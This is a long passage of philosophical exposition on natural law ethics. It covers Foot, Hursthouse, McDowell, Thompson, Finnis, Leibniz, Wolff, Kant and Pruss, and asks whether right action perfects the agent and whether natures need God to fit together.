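In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot had once tried to show that virtue benefits the person who has it. She compared injustice to an injury. Everyone has reason to want sound limbs, whatever else they want, and she argued that we need the virtues just as much, because other people can help or hinder us in almost anything we do. An obvious objection is that acting justly can sometimes mean losing everything. She replied that we should consider the value of being disposed to act justly, not the harm a single just act might bring us.

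By 1972 Philippa Foot had given up her argument that justice benefits the just person. She now thought that morality, like etiquette, gives reasons only to people who care about the right things, so someone who rejected it might be a villain without being irrational. In *Natural Goodness* she changed her mind again and argued that acting justly is part of being a good human being, whether or not it makes one's own life go better.

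Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), develops the standard in more detail. She proposes that we evaluate social animals by how well they are fitted to serve four ends:

- their own survival
- the continuation of their species
- their characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
- the good functioning of their social group

We can judge human character by the same four ends, though human beings pursue them through reason. The last end, the functioning of the group, concerns other people directly, whether or not the agent benefits. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder has served its hive well, and we needn't show that stinging was good for the bee. Similarly, we can call someone a good human being because she helps her group to function, even when she gains nothing from it.

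But a good member of a species may still fare badly. Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to serve in the SS and was sentenced to death. He wrote to his family that he and a companion would rather die than have the SS's deeds on their consciences. Foot thinks his choice was rational, and that a theory of rationality that can't account for it must be mistaken. By her standard, he was also a good human being, but he lost his life despite a strong desire to live.

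Most natural law theorists use "perfection" or "flourishing" to mean both being good as a human being and doing well as one, but the farm boy's case involves one without the other. Hursthouse also allows that circumstances may keep an individual from living well even if it has every quality its kind should have.

Foot still saw some connection between goodness and happiness. She asked Voorhoeve to imagine someone who enabled Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, to go on getting their horrible pleasures. That person wouldn't have benefited them, she said, so in at least one sense the human good excludes the pursuit of evil. This is persuasive about the Wests, but, as Foot accepted, it doesn't follow that a good person will be happy. According to Moral Apologetics, she thought that people who died for opposing the Nazis hadn't exactly sacrificed their happiness, because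 they had realised happiness was no longer possible for them.

So Foot keeps only part of the perfection thesis. She holds that wrongdoing makes us worse as human beings, but that doing right may leave us worse off. This deals fairly well with the suspicion that morality is self-interest, though the wrong-reason objection still applies if the traveller ought to help the stranger only because good human beings do.

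### The wolf who can ask why

In a 1995 paper, "Two Sorts of Naturalism", the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that has acquired reason. The wolf knows that wolves need to hunt in packs, but he notices that he could hang back and still take his share of the meat. If we tell him that he ought to join in because wolves need to cooperate, he can agree that they do and still ask why *he* should hunt. McDowell concludes that once an animal can reason, the nature of its species no longer has unquestioned authority over what it does.

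Levy (2009) raises a related objection in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, arguing that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but that it can't ground practical rationality or justify a more or less traditional list of virtues. A wolf could accept that he is a bad specimen, just as a man may accept that he has bad eyesight, without seeing what this has to do with his choices.

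Foot's answer begins with a question from her friend Warren Quinn, who asked why we should value being rational so highly if a rational person might do something vile. She would test a theory of rationality by whether it allows for justice. She thinks we usually make the mistake of starting with a theory, such as that rationality consists in satisfying our desires, and then trying to prove that just actions are rational by its standard.

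She illustrated this with a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve admitted he was torn about whether such a person was irrational. Foot thought the smoker was plainly being silly, and that it would be very hard to explain why ignoring one's future health is a defect of reason without implying that injustice is one too. On her account, human beings need both prudence and justice.

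This argument is strong against anyone who bases all reasons on present desires, but weaker against a wolf who cares about his own future but nobody else's. He can say that his future is his own, whereas the pack's dinner is not. Still, he would have to defend this restriction rather than assume that it is what being rational means.

Thompson thinks that McDowell has misunderstood what Foot is trying to do. He divides her position into three claims:

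- There could be a rational species whose members act on considerations such as "I promised", and not only on thoughts about how to get what they want.
- Human beings are a species of this kind.
- In human beings, sound reasoning gives weight to justice, benevolence and prudence.

Thompson allows that there could be rational animals who reason only about how to satisfy their appetites. They wouldn't be defective, just as an animal isn't defective for failing to see colours that its kind can't see. We know that we are different because we already treat a promise as a reason, not because we have studied human beings from outside, as a zoologist might. Thompson thinks such thoughts are true of us partly because human beings in general think this way. He says that our confidence in the validity of justice must at some level be "groundless".

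Thompson's reply to the wolf therefore depends on what rational wolves are like. If they characteristically reason only about how to fill their stomachs, this wolf hasn't made a mistake. But if it is in their nature to treat the pack's need as a reason, he is failing to see something a wolf should see.

This is probably the best way to defend Foot, but it gives her less than many natural law theorists want. It shows a person who already thinks that promises matter that there is nothing mysterious about this. But Callicles, who argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that it is naturally just for the strong to have more than the weak, can say that his view is also characteristic of how human beings think. Thompson says we should ask, "But is it so with us?", and argue from how things appear. People everywhere condemn treachery, but they also tend to admire those who get away with a great deal.

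### Which promptings of nature should we follow?

Hare's main criticism of Foot and Hursthouse is that they treat human nature as more unified than it is. We are naturally inclined to be prudent and to be fair, and sometimes to be neither, so we need some way to decide which inclinations to follow. Hare thinks we can't use Hursthouse's four ends to decide this, because people can pursue them well or badly. For example, a man who drives another family off their land may improve his own chances of survival, provide for his children, live more comfortably and strengthen his clan.

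Foot and Hursthouse can say that they never meant to derive morality from what people usually do, and they admit that their standards involve evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nature guides our reasoning in Foot's theory but doesn't directly determine what we should do, and ethical naturalists expect us to examine and criticise our conception of human life. We might then condemn the land-grabber because human beings need to live without fear of their neighbours.

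That seems right, but the family he has driven out needs security and his own family may need land. To explain why he may not put his family's need first in this way, we have to assume that the other family's needs count too. If nature gives us both the desire to dominate and the desire to be fair, we can't justify preferring fairness just by pointing out that it is natural.

Hare concludes that faith in God and openness to divine commands can help us choose which ideals of a good life to live by. Fairness might guide some of these choices without a divine command. If we can recognise by reason that other people's needs matter, we can use that to criticise our natural desires, whether or not we believe in God. But the standard then comes from reason, and what remains of Foot's theory looks more like Finnis's, which begins with what we can understand to be worth pursuing.

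### Strangers outside the pack

Wolves cooperate with their own pack and sometimes kill wolves from other packs, and a wolf that does both may be an excellent wolf. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to derive duties to strangers from how a social species lives. It is especially difficult for Hursthouse, because the fourth end by which she evaluates social animals is the good functioning of their group.

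Voorhoeve asked Foot why we should look at the way of life of a species rather than that of a herd, a society or a family. She replied that perhaps there are no strict boundaries. City foxes, for example, need speed less than country foxes do. She also thought it an advantage of her approach that moral norms could vary somewhat between societies. This flexibility is sensible for foxes, but it is risky when a group treats outsiders badly, because a town may run very well even if its people ignore every tourist who loses his medicine.

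Foot insisted that some needs are common to all human beings. Everyone needs courage, for instance, because everyone faces danger and loss. Help from strangers is plausibly another common need, since people fall ill on journeys and groups can't always look after their own members. If so, human beings need to be willing to help people outside their own group. The traveller can then have a duty to a tourist even if they share no political community.

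This argument is harder to extend beyond our species. Thompson's 2004 paper "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" explores a version of the problem. Suppose the medicine belonged to an intelligent visitor from another planet. Human beings have never needed to rely on such visitors, so a rule based on what we need from one another may not cover this one. Yet it would be strange if the traveller owed him less than she would owe a human tourist just because he belongs to another species.

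A defender can say that a species norm governs how human beings should act, but doesn't limit whom they should care about. We think people who torture cats have something badly wrong with them, although cats aren't human. This is a good reply, but the defender still has to explain why kindness to cats belongs to a good human will. One possible explanation is that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to each other. A simpler one is that torture hurts the cat, and a decent person cares about that. The simpler explanation works equally well for the visitor's illness, but it starts with what is bad for him, not with what human life requires.

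### Can we do without Finnis's last chapter?

Finnis's theory is the other main candidate for a natural law ethics without God, even though he believes in God. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* he explains the basic goods, justice, rights and law before he turns to God in the final chapter. Many readers have assumed they could drop that chapter and keep the rest. Murphy examined this assumption in a 2007 article, "Finnis on Nature, Reason, God".

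An obvious reason to detach the chapter is that Finnis doesn't use God's existence as a premise when he argues for the requirements of practical reasonableness. Murphy later complains in *God and Moral Law* that standard natural law theory leaves God in the background, which also suggests that an atheist could follow most of Finnis's reasoning about what to do.

Finnis largely agrees about that reasoning. Early in the book he says he can set out a theory of natural law without raising the question of God's existence, nature or will. But he thinks further explanation is still needed. We can explain how molecules move and still ask why there are any molecules. Finnis thinks we can ask similar questions about human goods and our ability to understand them, and he argues in the last chapter that the answer lies in an uncaused cause.

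Finnis also gives God a practical role. If God favours the common good, someone who loves God has a reason to favour it beyond those the good itself provides. But Finnis admits that without revelation we can't be sure enough that the cause of everything is a being we could love in this way.

An atheist who sets aside the last chapter therefore loses a possible explanation of why such goods exist, and one reason for making great sacrifices for other people. She keeps Finnis's arguments against unfairness and indifference, whose strength doesn't depend on the chapter. If those arguments give the traveller a reason to return the medicine, she has it whether or not she believes in God. Otherwise, the chapter gives her one only if she loves God and believes that he cares about the stranger.

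## How did Leibniz and Wolff join one's own perfection to that of others?

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) thought love could connect the traveller's good with the stranger's, because to love people is to find part of one's own happiness in theirs. Christian Wolff, who corresponded with Leibniz about the concept of perfection, derived a whole system of duties from it. Neither thought that God's commands make acts right. But Leibniz relied on God to ensure that nobody loses by being just, while Wolff thought that nature alone could oblige us.

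### Leibniz on love and justice

In 1693 Leibniz wrote a preface to his *Codex Iuris Gentium*, a collection of diplomatic documents. In the translation in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, he defines justice with the help of several other terms:

1. To love someone is to delight in that person's happiness, or to make it part of one's own.
2. Benevolence is the habit of loving.
3. Charity is benevolence towards everyone.
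4. Wisdom is the science of happiness.
5. Justice is the charity of the wise, meaning charity that follows the guidance of wisdom.

Leibniz uses this definition against Carneades, an ancient sceptic who supposedly called justice folly because it requires us to look after other people's interests and ignore our own. He replies that just people don't ignore their own interests, since the happiness of others is one of the things that make them happy. Someone who understands a painting by Raphael enjoys looking at it even if it never earns him any money. Leibniz says that when the beautiful thing can itself be happy, our enjoyment of it becomes pure love.

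According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics*, Leibniz thought that pleasure is the perception of perfection, and that perfection is harmony, or unity in variety. So if the traveller saw clearly what is good in the stranger, she would take pleasure in it. But she also perceives harmony at her concert. Leibniz thought that music gives us only a confused perception of harmony, and that distinct knowledge brings purer and more lasting pleasure. This may count in the stranger's favour, though a listener who has studied the score could say that she perceives the music's harmony distinctly too.

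Parts of Leibniz's theory look egoistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* quotes notes from 1670–71 in which he says that we seek even the good of those we love for the pleasure it gives us, and that "no one can be obligated except for his own good". Yet he distinguishes between a calculating man, who wants another's good *for* his own good, as a master wants his servant to be well, and a father, who wants his son's good *as if* it were his own. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, satisfying any desire gives us pleasure, but that pleasure needn't be what we desired.

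This is a good answer to the charge that love is selfish. A mother whose daughter is ill will be delighted if her daughter recovers, but she wouldn't take a drug that made her falsely believe this had happened, because she wants the recovery itself. The answer works less well for people who feel no such delight. Leibniz blames moral failure on ignorance, error or inattention, so he could say that an indifferent traveller hasn't properly considered the stranger. Even if he is right about her, the pleasure she would feel explains how she could come to care about the stranger, not why she ought to.

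### Three degrees of right

Leibniz distinguishes three degrees of natural right and matches each with a precept from Roman law.

| Degree | Precept | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict right | Injure no one | To keep the peace and avoid misery | Not pouring away the stranger's medicine |
| Equity | Give each his due | To increase happiness in this life | Bringing the medicine to him |
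| Piety | Live honourably | To serve God's government of the universe | Bearing great pain for the sake of others |

A breach of strict right gives the victim grounds for legal action, or for war if there is no state. Equity also includes duties that nobody can sue us for neglecting, such as gratitude and giving to the poor. In these cases the other person has only a moral claim, although a state can pass a law that makes it a legal one.

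Leibniz illustrates the difference with a story from Xenophon about the young Cyrus, who had to judge between two boys. The stronger had forced the weaker to exchange coats, because each boy's coat fitted the other better. Cyrus ruled in favour of the stronger boy, but his teacher told him he should have asked who owned each coat, not whom it fitted. He could consider the fit when he had coats of his own to give away. By the same reasoning, the traveller couldn't keep the pills just because her own heart was weaker than the stranger's.

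The Internet Encyclopedia holds that only piety, and not strict right or equity, obliges us to save a drowning man. This seems to make equity too narrow, since in the preface equity already requires us to benefit everyone, as far as befits each person. So the duty to bring the stranger his medicine plausibly belongs to equity, and Leibniz can explain it without mentioning God or an afterlife.

Piety also covers duties that seem to concern nobody else, such as the duty not to abuse our own bodies. Leibniz says we owe ourselves and our property to God, and that misusing them matters to the universe much as misusing property matters to a state.

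### Is everything honourable also useful?

Leibniz turns to God when justice requires great sacrifice. Philosophers had taught that we should bear the greatest pains for others, and had appealed to the dignity and joy of a virtuous mind. Leibniz agrees that these are great goods, but doubts that they outweigh every evil for everyone, since people without the right education or way of life may hardly feel them. He says that proving universally "that everything honourable is useful and that everything base is harmful" requires assuming that the soul is immortal and that God rules the universe.

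This claim concerns only what a proof that applies to everybody requires. A well-educated person could still find a just life worthwhile without believing in God, and Leibniz elsewhere allowed that "an inferior degree of natural law" could be valid for atheists. The claim also does not mean that rewards make acts just, since Leibniz thought that the rules of justice are as independent of God's choice as those of arithmetic.

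Besides using God as a premise in the proof, Leibniz says that God's power and providence ensure that every right action is rewarded and every sin punished. If he is right, the farm boy who died rather than join the SS lost nothing in the end. But if there is no God, the boy may have lost his life without reward, and Leibniz couldn't say that his choice was useful to him.

Leibniz called hope of reward a mercenary motive and thought that the most just people act from love. If someone objects that a person who counts on this reward isn't really just, he can reply that the guarantee removes a reason *not* to be just, rather than providing the reason to be just. This fits his account of love, but fits less easily with his early remark that people can be obligated only for their own good. Gregory Brown, whom the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, concludes that for Leibniz there is no obligation without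 motivation, and no motivation without concern for one's own good. On that interpretation, the farm boy's obligation may have depended on an afterlife, which is much harder to accept than the claim that belief in an afterlife would have comforted him.

Duns Scotus had asked whether we would put God's glory before our own salvation. For Leibniz this choice can't arise, because God's happiness constitutes the happiness of anyone who loves him. Scotus could reply that we can still use the question to learn which of the two a person cares about more.

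### Wolff's two formulas

Wolff published his *German Ethics* in 1720. Walschots explains in *The Principle of Morality in Eighteenth-Century German Philosophy* that Wolff considered actions good if they make a person's internal state (body and soul) and external state (such as reputation and finances) more perfect. Wolff defined perfection as the agreement of different things in a single end, as the parts of a clock work together to show the right time. A human life is more perfect the better its successive states agree with one another and with human nature. Overeating is bad because it causes pain and dullness, which conflict with the body's natural state. Doing mathematics is good because it exercises the soul's power to know.

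Wolff states his basic rule in two ways. In section 12 he says "do that which makes you and your state or that of another more perfect". In section 19 he says "do what makes you and your state more perfect", although he refers back to section 12. If we take section 19 literally, the traveller need only ask what the trip to the stranger's door will do for her own perfection.

Joachim Lange, Wolff's main opponent at Halle, who brought about his exile from Prussia, accused him of egoism for this reason. Some of Wolff's followers tried to repair the rule. Joachim Georg Darjes, quoted in Hüning's *Christian Wolffs „allgemeine Regel der menschlichen Handlungen“* (2004), dropped the reference to others because he thought the rest of the rule already contained it. He agreed that making one's own perfection the final end would be egoistic, but he took the rule to require acting as a perfect human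 being would. This avoids egoism, but we then have to know how a perfect human being would treat strangers.

Alexander Baumgarten, who wrote influential textbooks based on Wolff, told his readers to seek the perfection that makes them a more perfect end *or* a more perfect means. Someone who develops her talents but is no use to anyone is therefore less perfect than she could be. That gives the traveller a reason to be helpful, but the reason still seems to start from her own gain in perfection.

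### Whose perfection did Wolff mean?

In *Wolff, the Pursuit of Perfection and What We Owe to Each Other*, Bacin (2023) argues that Wolff's notion of perfection is largely agent-neutral, so everyone shares the goal of perfecting human beings in general. In a 1721 lecture on Chinese philosophy, Wolff said that we should direct our free actions to the perfection of the whole world. He also held that we take pleasure in any perfection we perceive, whoever has it. In his view, our duties to ourselves and to others have the same content, and we should even regard other people as if they were the same person as ourselves.

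Bacin finds further evidence in Wolff's treatment of lying. Wolff defines a lie as an untruth that harms someone else, so for him it isn't a lie to mislead a man with a sword about where his victim has gone. Although Wolff is discussing duties to others, he includes the liar's loss of trust and reputation among the bad effects of lying. Bacin thinks this is because the liar's own perfection is also part of the common goal. That is possible, but Wolff may just have wanted to give his readers an extra reason to be honest.

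The main evidence on the other side is Wolff's rule, in his Latin work on universal practical philosophy, that a duty to oneself takes priority over a conflicting duty to others. By his definition, they conflict when I can perfect someone else only by neglecting my own perfection or making myself less perfect. Wolff is less explicit in the *German Ethics*, but Bacin thinks he takes the same view there.

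### The audition and the heart pills

Suppose the traveller is a young violinist on her way to an audition. If she brings the stranger his heart pills, she will lose her place at a conservatory, and her playing will suffer for years. If she doesn't, he will probably have a heart attack.

On the agent-relative reading of Wolff, her goal is her own perfection. The audition would develop her abilities, and the stranger's health matters only if it affects her, so she should go to the audition. Since Wolff is talking about duties, not permissions, helping the stranger would even seem to be wrong. Kolbe, who gave up his life for another prisoner, would apparently have done wrong too.

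On the agent-neutral reading, she has to consider his perfection as well as her own. She stands to lose some of her progress as a musician, while he may lose his life and every perfection that depends on it. Wolff speaks freely of greater and lesser perfection, so he needn't share Finnis's doubts about comparing these losses, and he can conclude that she should bring him the pills.

The second answer is much better, but it conflicts with the rule of priority. The rule could be read as a division of labour, since Wolff says that people needn't demand from others what they can achieve by their own powers, and each of us is usually in the best position to develop our own abilities. In most cases, then, we might perfect humanity best by starting with ourselves. But the stranger can't fetch pills that he doesn't know how to find, so a rule that was only a guide to what usually works should give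 way here. Wolff instead presents the rule as a general principle of the utmost importance.

He could also deny the conflict by arguing that a violinist who doesn't help a man having a heart attack makes herself less perfect. This is plausible only because we already think she ought to help him. Bacin acknowledges that Wolff describes the relation between the two kinds of duty in conflicting terms. His interpretation explains much of what Wolff says about other people, but the rule of priority still fits the agent-relative reading better.

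### Does the law of nature bind an atheist?

Wolff writes in section 20 of the *German Ethics*, which Hüning quotes, that the law of nature would hold even if human beings had no superior who could bind them to it, and even if there were no God. He says elsewhere that someone who denies God's existence must still recognise natural obligation.

This position was unusual. Hüning (2002) explains in *Die Grenzen der Toleranz und die Rechtsstellung der Atheisten* that most natural law theorists of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries thought the state could punish atheists. They believed that natural law binds us only if we believe in divine justice, so an atheist seemed to reject morality altogether.

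Wolff could disagree because he had a different account of obligation. According to Blank's *Christian Wolff on Common Notions and Duties of Esteem*, Wolff thought that to oblige someone to act is to connect a motive with the act. A legislator does this by threatening punishment. Nature does it too, because once we understand ourselves and the world, we see that some acts are good for us and others are bad, and atheists can see this as well as anyone else.

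Wolff meant that the same acts would still be good or bad if things could stand as they do without God, though he didn't think the world could in fact exist without God. Baumgarten agreed that atheists can know good from evil, but denied that they can fully grasp the morality of actions, because the connections between acts and their effects exist only through God's will. Wolff seems right about what an atheist needs to know, since the traveller can see why the stranger needs his pills without knowing why there are human hearts.

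Nature may not always provide a strong enough motive. Leibniz introduced God's government because justice sometimes demands a sacrifice that nothing in this life makes up for. Wolff has less need of God's government if duties to oneself always take priority, but then he has trouble explaining why anyone should make such a sacrifice. His account of obligation also seems too broad, given Prichard's point that we call people who wantonly hurt themselves foolish rather than wrong.

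### Kant's two objections

Immanuel Kant's first objection, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), was that perfection is an external ground of duty. He thought that a moral law binds us unconditionally only if our own reason gives it to us. If I ought to do something because it makes me or the world more perfect, I seem to be bound only if I care about that result. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he added that perfection in a human being is just talent and skill, which we value for the ends they serve. He thought that we pursue such ends for the happiness we expect from them, and concluded that Wolff's theory rests on a desire for happiness.

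Kant also complained that the concept of perfection is too indeterminate to tell us what to do, and that people who try to make it definite tend to assume the morality they want to explain. Wolff had conceded part of this. Walschots notes that Wolff called his own rule an indeterminate standard, which we can apply only with further knowledge of human beings and the world.

The objection about external grounds is strong against Wolff's account of obligation, which depends on motives that nature gives us, but weaker against the idea that other people's perfection gives us reasons. The stranger's health lies outside the traveller's will, but she can have a reason to protect it whether or not she cares about him. Kant also has to explain, on his own principle, why the stranger's illness matters.

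Kant's second objection, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), is that I can't have a duty to perfect another person. People perfect themselves by using their own powers, and nobody can do that for them. I can pay for your violin lessons, but you have to practise. He concluded that we should aim at our own perfection and other people's *happiness*.

Bacin replies that Kant has a narrower idea of perfection than Wolff, who includes a person's state as well as the exercise of her powers. I can improve your health, finances or reputation without doing anything that only you can do. Johann Christian Schwab, a follower of Wolff, had already answered Kant in 1798 by arguing that promoting other people's happiness also promotes their perfection.

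This is a good reply and easily covers the stranger's pills, but it also brings Wolff closer to Kant. As Bacin points out, Wolff's duties to ourselves concern developing our abilities, while his duties to others concern their condition and happiness. It is then hard to see how the two sets of duties can be identical, as Wolff said they were. They can still serve the same goal if a better condition helps people develop themselves, as regaining his health might help the stranger.

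## Why might natural law need God to explain why natures fit together?

Wolff could treat duties to ourselves and duties to others as serving one goal because human perfections are mostly compatible. The stranger, for example, can get his health back without making the traveller a worse musician. Leibniz relied on God's government of the universe to guarantee this sort of fit in the end. Anyone who bases ethics on natures alone has to say whether natures could have failed to fit together and, if so, why they haven't.

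Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Perfection: acting rightly perfects the person who acts.
- Harmony: what perfects one being is, broadly speaking, good for others too.
- Worth: what perfects a being is good in itself, and not only good for that being because its nature calls for it.

A theory of natures can partly secure Perfection. Feser (2011), in *Does morality depend on God*, gives the example of a liana vine, which flourishes by taking in water and growing in a certain pattern. The vine's nature determines this, and we can normally discover it without mentioning God. Feser thinks the same is true of human beings. If acting rightly means acting according to our nature, it will perfect us. But the liana's nature doesn't make the liana good for anything else. It climbs trees to reach the light, and a heavy growth of lianas can kill a tree.

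Even if Perfection is true, right action may perfect an agent only slightly. In *More on the centrality of morality*, Pruss (2025) imagines animals that live almost exactly like wolves, except that every couple of months they choose whether to inconvenience the pack very slightly. These animals are moral agents, but morality is only a small part of their flourishing. Pruss thinks morality is much more central to ours because our nature is different. So how much right action perfects an agent depends on the agent's nature.

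### Two species that ruin each other

Imagine a planet with two rational species, the Dammers and the Drainers. Dammers flourish by flooding valleys. They raise their children on the lakes they make, and a Dammer who never helps to make one is as stunted as a human who never has a friend. Drainers flourish by emptying lakes and farming the land beneath them. There are so few valleys that neither species can make a new lake or farm without destroying what the other has made. Neither species hates the other, but neither can flourish fully without ruining the other.

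Suppose a Dammer understands all this. If the right act for her is whatever perfects her as a Dammer, she ought to flood the next valley. By the same reasoning, the Drainers who live there ought to stop her. Perfection holds for both groups, but Harmony fails. Worth may still hold, since a lake full of fish and a well-kept farm both seem worth having.

Most of us would tell the two species to share the valleys. A natural law theorist can agree, for instance by appealing to Murphy's agent-neutral reasons, which would require a Dammer to count the Drainers' good as well as her own. But if she ought to give up half the valleys, she ought to do something that leaves her less than fully developed as a Dammer. Sharing might make up for this loss if Dammers also need to live in peace with other rational beings, but nothing in the idea of a nature requires them to have this need, and we can imagine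 Dammers without it.

So anyone who thinks both that right action perfects us and that we owe something to others has to assume Harmony. The same problem could arise within a single species if each member flourished by dominating the rest. The traveller's nature doesn't seem to require domination, but is this just good luck?

### Could a nature make cruelty right?

The Dammers don't want to hurt anyone, but we can also imagine a species whose nature is to be cruel. Critics of divine command theory often ask what would be right if God commanded something horrible. Pruss (2015), in *Natural law and participation in God*, puts a similar question to natural law theorists, who seem to imply that horrible acts would be right for a being whose nature required them. In May 2021 Pruss returned to the problem, using the example of cruelty. We can combine the two posts into one argument:

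1. According to natural law theory, the right act for a being is the one that accords with its nature.
2. So if a rational being's nature required cruelty, cruelty would be right for that being.
3. Cruelty couldn't be right for any rational being.
4. So, if natural law theory is true, no rational being could have a nature that requires cruelty.
5. It would be too much of a coincidence if all the horrible natures just happened to be impossible, so we should look for an explanation.
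6. If every nature is a way of participating in God, and God is perfectly good, then no nature could require cruelty.
7. So natural law theorists have some reason to think that every nature is a way of participating in God.

In this tradition, to participate in something is to have, in a limited way, a perfection which that thing has by its own nature. Siniscalchi (2015), in *Modified Divine Commands, Atheistic Moral Realism, and Thomistic Natural Law*, gives the example of water on a fire, which is hot only because it shares in the fire's heat. In his 2021 post, Pruss speaks of imitating God instead. Artistic work is good for us because it fulfils our nature, but he thinks we can still ask what makes it suitable as the end of any nature. Suppose we met decent, intelligent aliens who spent much of their time on an activity that seemed pointless to us, and they told us it was good in itself.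 We might believe them and still wonder what was good about it. Pruss answers that such things are good because they imitate God. He finds this easy to see with friendship, knowledge and aesthetic appreciation, but less clear with play.

Someone might reject step 3 and say that cruelty would be right for sufficiently strange beings. A commenter on the 2015 post raised the example of the Space Cannibals, fictional aliens with values very different from ours. Pruss suggested that such aliens might only seem to make moral judgments. He compared them to beings who talk about "sets" but take it as an axiom that no set has exactly three members. Presumably they aren't talking about sets at all. He accepted that a theist who defends natural law this way has to say that intelligent aliens don't exist, or largely share our morality, or only appear to have a morality. That is a strong claim to make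 without any evidence about aliens. But step 3 is plausible, since we don't usually think that torture would become acceptable if it suited the torturer's nature.

In the comments on the 2015 post, Pruss wrote, "I am not actually a natural lawyer", though he accepted the Aristotelian account of natures on which the theory depends. In *Book in Progress* (2019), he announced a book called *Norms, Natures and God*, which would argue that natures solve problems in ethics and several other fields, but that, especially after Darwin, an Aristotelian has to believe in God to be intellectually satisfied. He put draft chapters online and later said he still had to revise them. The book seems not to have come out. Pruss's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a talk called "God and fine-tuning in ethics and epistemology", but not the book, and Baylor University's *Baylor Philosopher Honored for Excellence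 in Teaching and Scholarship* (2025) mentions only the Oxford lectures from which the book grew.

### Squirrels, salmon and the circle of life

The argument about cruelty doesn't exclude the Dammers. They want to make lakes, not to drown farms, and making a lake could well be a way of imitating a creator. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports Worth but not Harmony. Pruss came closer to supporting Harmony in three posts of 29 September 2021, which rework two of Aquinas's arguments for God's existence.

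*The Fourth Way, remixed* (Pruss 2021) begins by comparing species. A sheep's nature explains why a four-legged sheep is a better specimen than a three-legged one, but not why a human being has more good than a sparrow, or a sparrow more than a worm. An earthworm with a brain as big as a dog's would be a worse earthworm, because it couldn't burrow as well. Pruss suggests that some species share more fully than others in God's perfections. A sparrow comes closer than a worm to being everywhere at once, for example, because it moves faster. That example is rather strained. Pruss also notes that some Aristotelians deny that comparisons between species make sense at all.

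Pruss (2021), in *The Fifth Way, also remixed*, thinks we should want to know why creatures across millions of species mostly seem to do what their natures aim at. It is logically possible that the purpose of salmon is to prove theorems in topology and that every salmon has failed. We find this ridiculous because salmon have the wrong brains for topology, but Pruss points out that this is a good reason only if creatures mostly manage to do what their natures aim at.

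In the last post of the day, Pruss imagines squirrels that characteristically scratch themselves almost to death. Even if their nature aimed at this, we couldn't see what was good about it. Real squirrels grow and reproduce, which we can recognise as good without knowing anything about the nature of squirrels. What they do also fits fairly well with the good of other species. His argument goes roughly like this:

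1. Each creature's nature fixes what is good for that creature.
2. Nothing in this ensures that creatures' ends will make sense to us as goods, or that pursuing them will fit the good of other species.
3. But the ends of actual creatures mostly do make sense to us as goods, and creatures' pursuit of them fits the good of other species to a significant extent.
4. So we need an explanation that goes beyond the natures themselves.
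5. An intelligent being who directs all natural things to their ends would explain it very well.

The first half of step 3 supports Worth, and the second half supports Harmony. Church Life Journal's *Natural Law Is Not Only About Human Beings* makes a much stronger claim, that we can't pursue the true interests of human beings without also pursuing those of other creatures. Pruss only needs natures to fit together to a large extent, which is easier to defend.

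Pruss himself supplies an objection to the first half of step 3. In April 2022 he observed that a cat could never see what is good about human virtue. At best it might notice that virtue helps people get food and raise children. Similarly, octopuses might pursue some great good that we can't grasp, and we would mistake it for something more familiar. He still thinks it reasonable to suppose that we pursue every major type of good that other animals on earth do. But if we can recognise only the goods we understand, it is hardly surprising that the goods we recognise make sense to us.

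Step 5 also needs more support. Aquinas says that things without knowledge can't move towards an end unless someone directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. But he also thought that a nature, unlike an arrow, works towards its end from within. Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, explains that Aquinas tried to keep both ideas by placing the ends of natural things within God's wider ordering of the universe. Koons (2022), in *The Fifth Way*, finds that Aquinas's argument gives no good reason to infer an intelligence from ends in nature. He adds that the argument might lead only to many finite minds. Pruss's version does a little better against this second objection. If one mind had designed the Dammers and another the Drainers, we wouldn't expect the two species to get on, so a fit between species suggests a single plan, though several minds could have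 worked together on it.

### Do necessary truths need an explanation?

Walter, a reader of the 2021 post on cruelty, objected that if no being could flourish by making others suffer, this would be true even without God, just as arithmetic would be. He concluded that belief in God adds nothing to natural law. Wielenberg thinks much the same about ethics as a whole. Siniscalchi quotes him as saying that basic moral truths are axioms that no being makes true or controls.

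Pruss replied that what is possible depends on what things, and above all God, can bring about. He gave the example of a world in which the just suffer terribly forever while the wicked enjoy themselves, which most traditional theists think is impossible because God wouldn't create it. Walter answered that square circles are impossible whatever powers anyone has, and that horrible natures are impossible in the same way.

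Few atheists will accept Pruss's account of possibility, but he doesn't need all of it, because a truth can be necessary and still have an explanation. There couldn't be a largest prime number, and Euclid's proof shows why. So it makes sense to ask why there couldn't be a cruel nature. But the answer, like Euclid's, might not depend on God. Perhaps only something good can be the end of a nature, and other people's suffering isn't good. We would then have one basic truth about suffering instead of a long series of coincidences. Pruss similarly allows that God's goodness may have no further explanation, and says that one unexplained necessity is much less of a problem than many. By that standard, the two explanations seem about equally good.

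The explanation without God has a drawback for natural law theorists. If the badness of suffering limits which natures there can be, then natures aren't the deepest source of good and bad, and anyone who accepts this has moved closer to Plato's view.

### Would a Form of the Good do as well?

Pruss allowed in 2015 that natures might be ways of participating in Plato's Form of the Good instead of in God. He thinks Plato's theory has trouble with goodness within a species, because it requires a perfect Sheep that is immaterial but still a sheep. Pruss asks whether this Sheep would be male or female, and whether it would have an even number of hairs. But a philosopher could explain what is good for a sheep by its Aristotelian nature and use the Form only to explain goodness in general, which is all Pruss uses God for.

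J. P. Moreland and William Lane Craig, whom Siniscalchi quotes, say they can't understand how justice could simply exist without any persons to be just. This is a reasonable complaint, but a Platonist may find it equally hard to understand how a sparrow resembles God by flying. Walter raised a further difficulty for both theories: unless we already know that ugliness isn't good, we can't tell whether imitating God would involve making ugly things. Pruss can reply that he wants to explain why certain things are good, not how we find out that they are.

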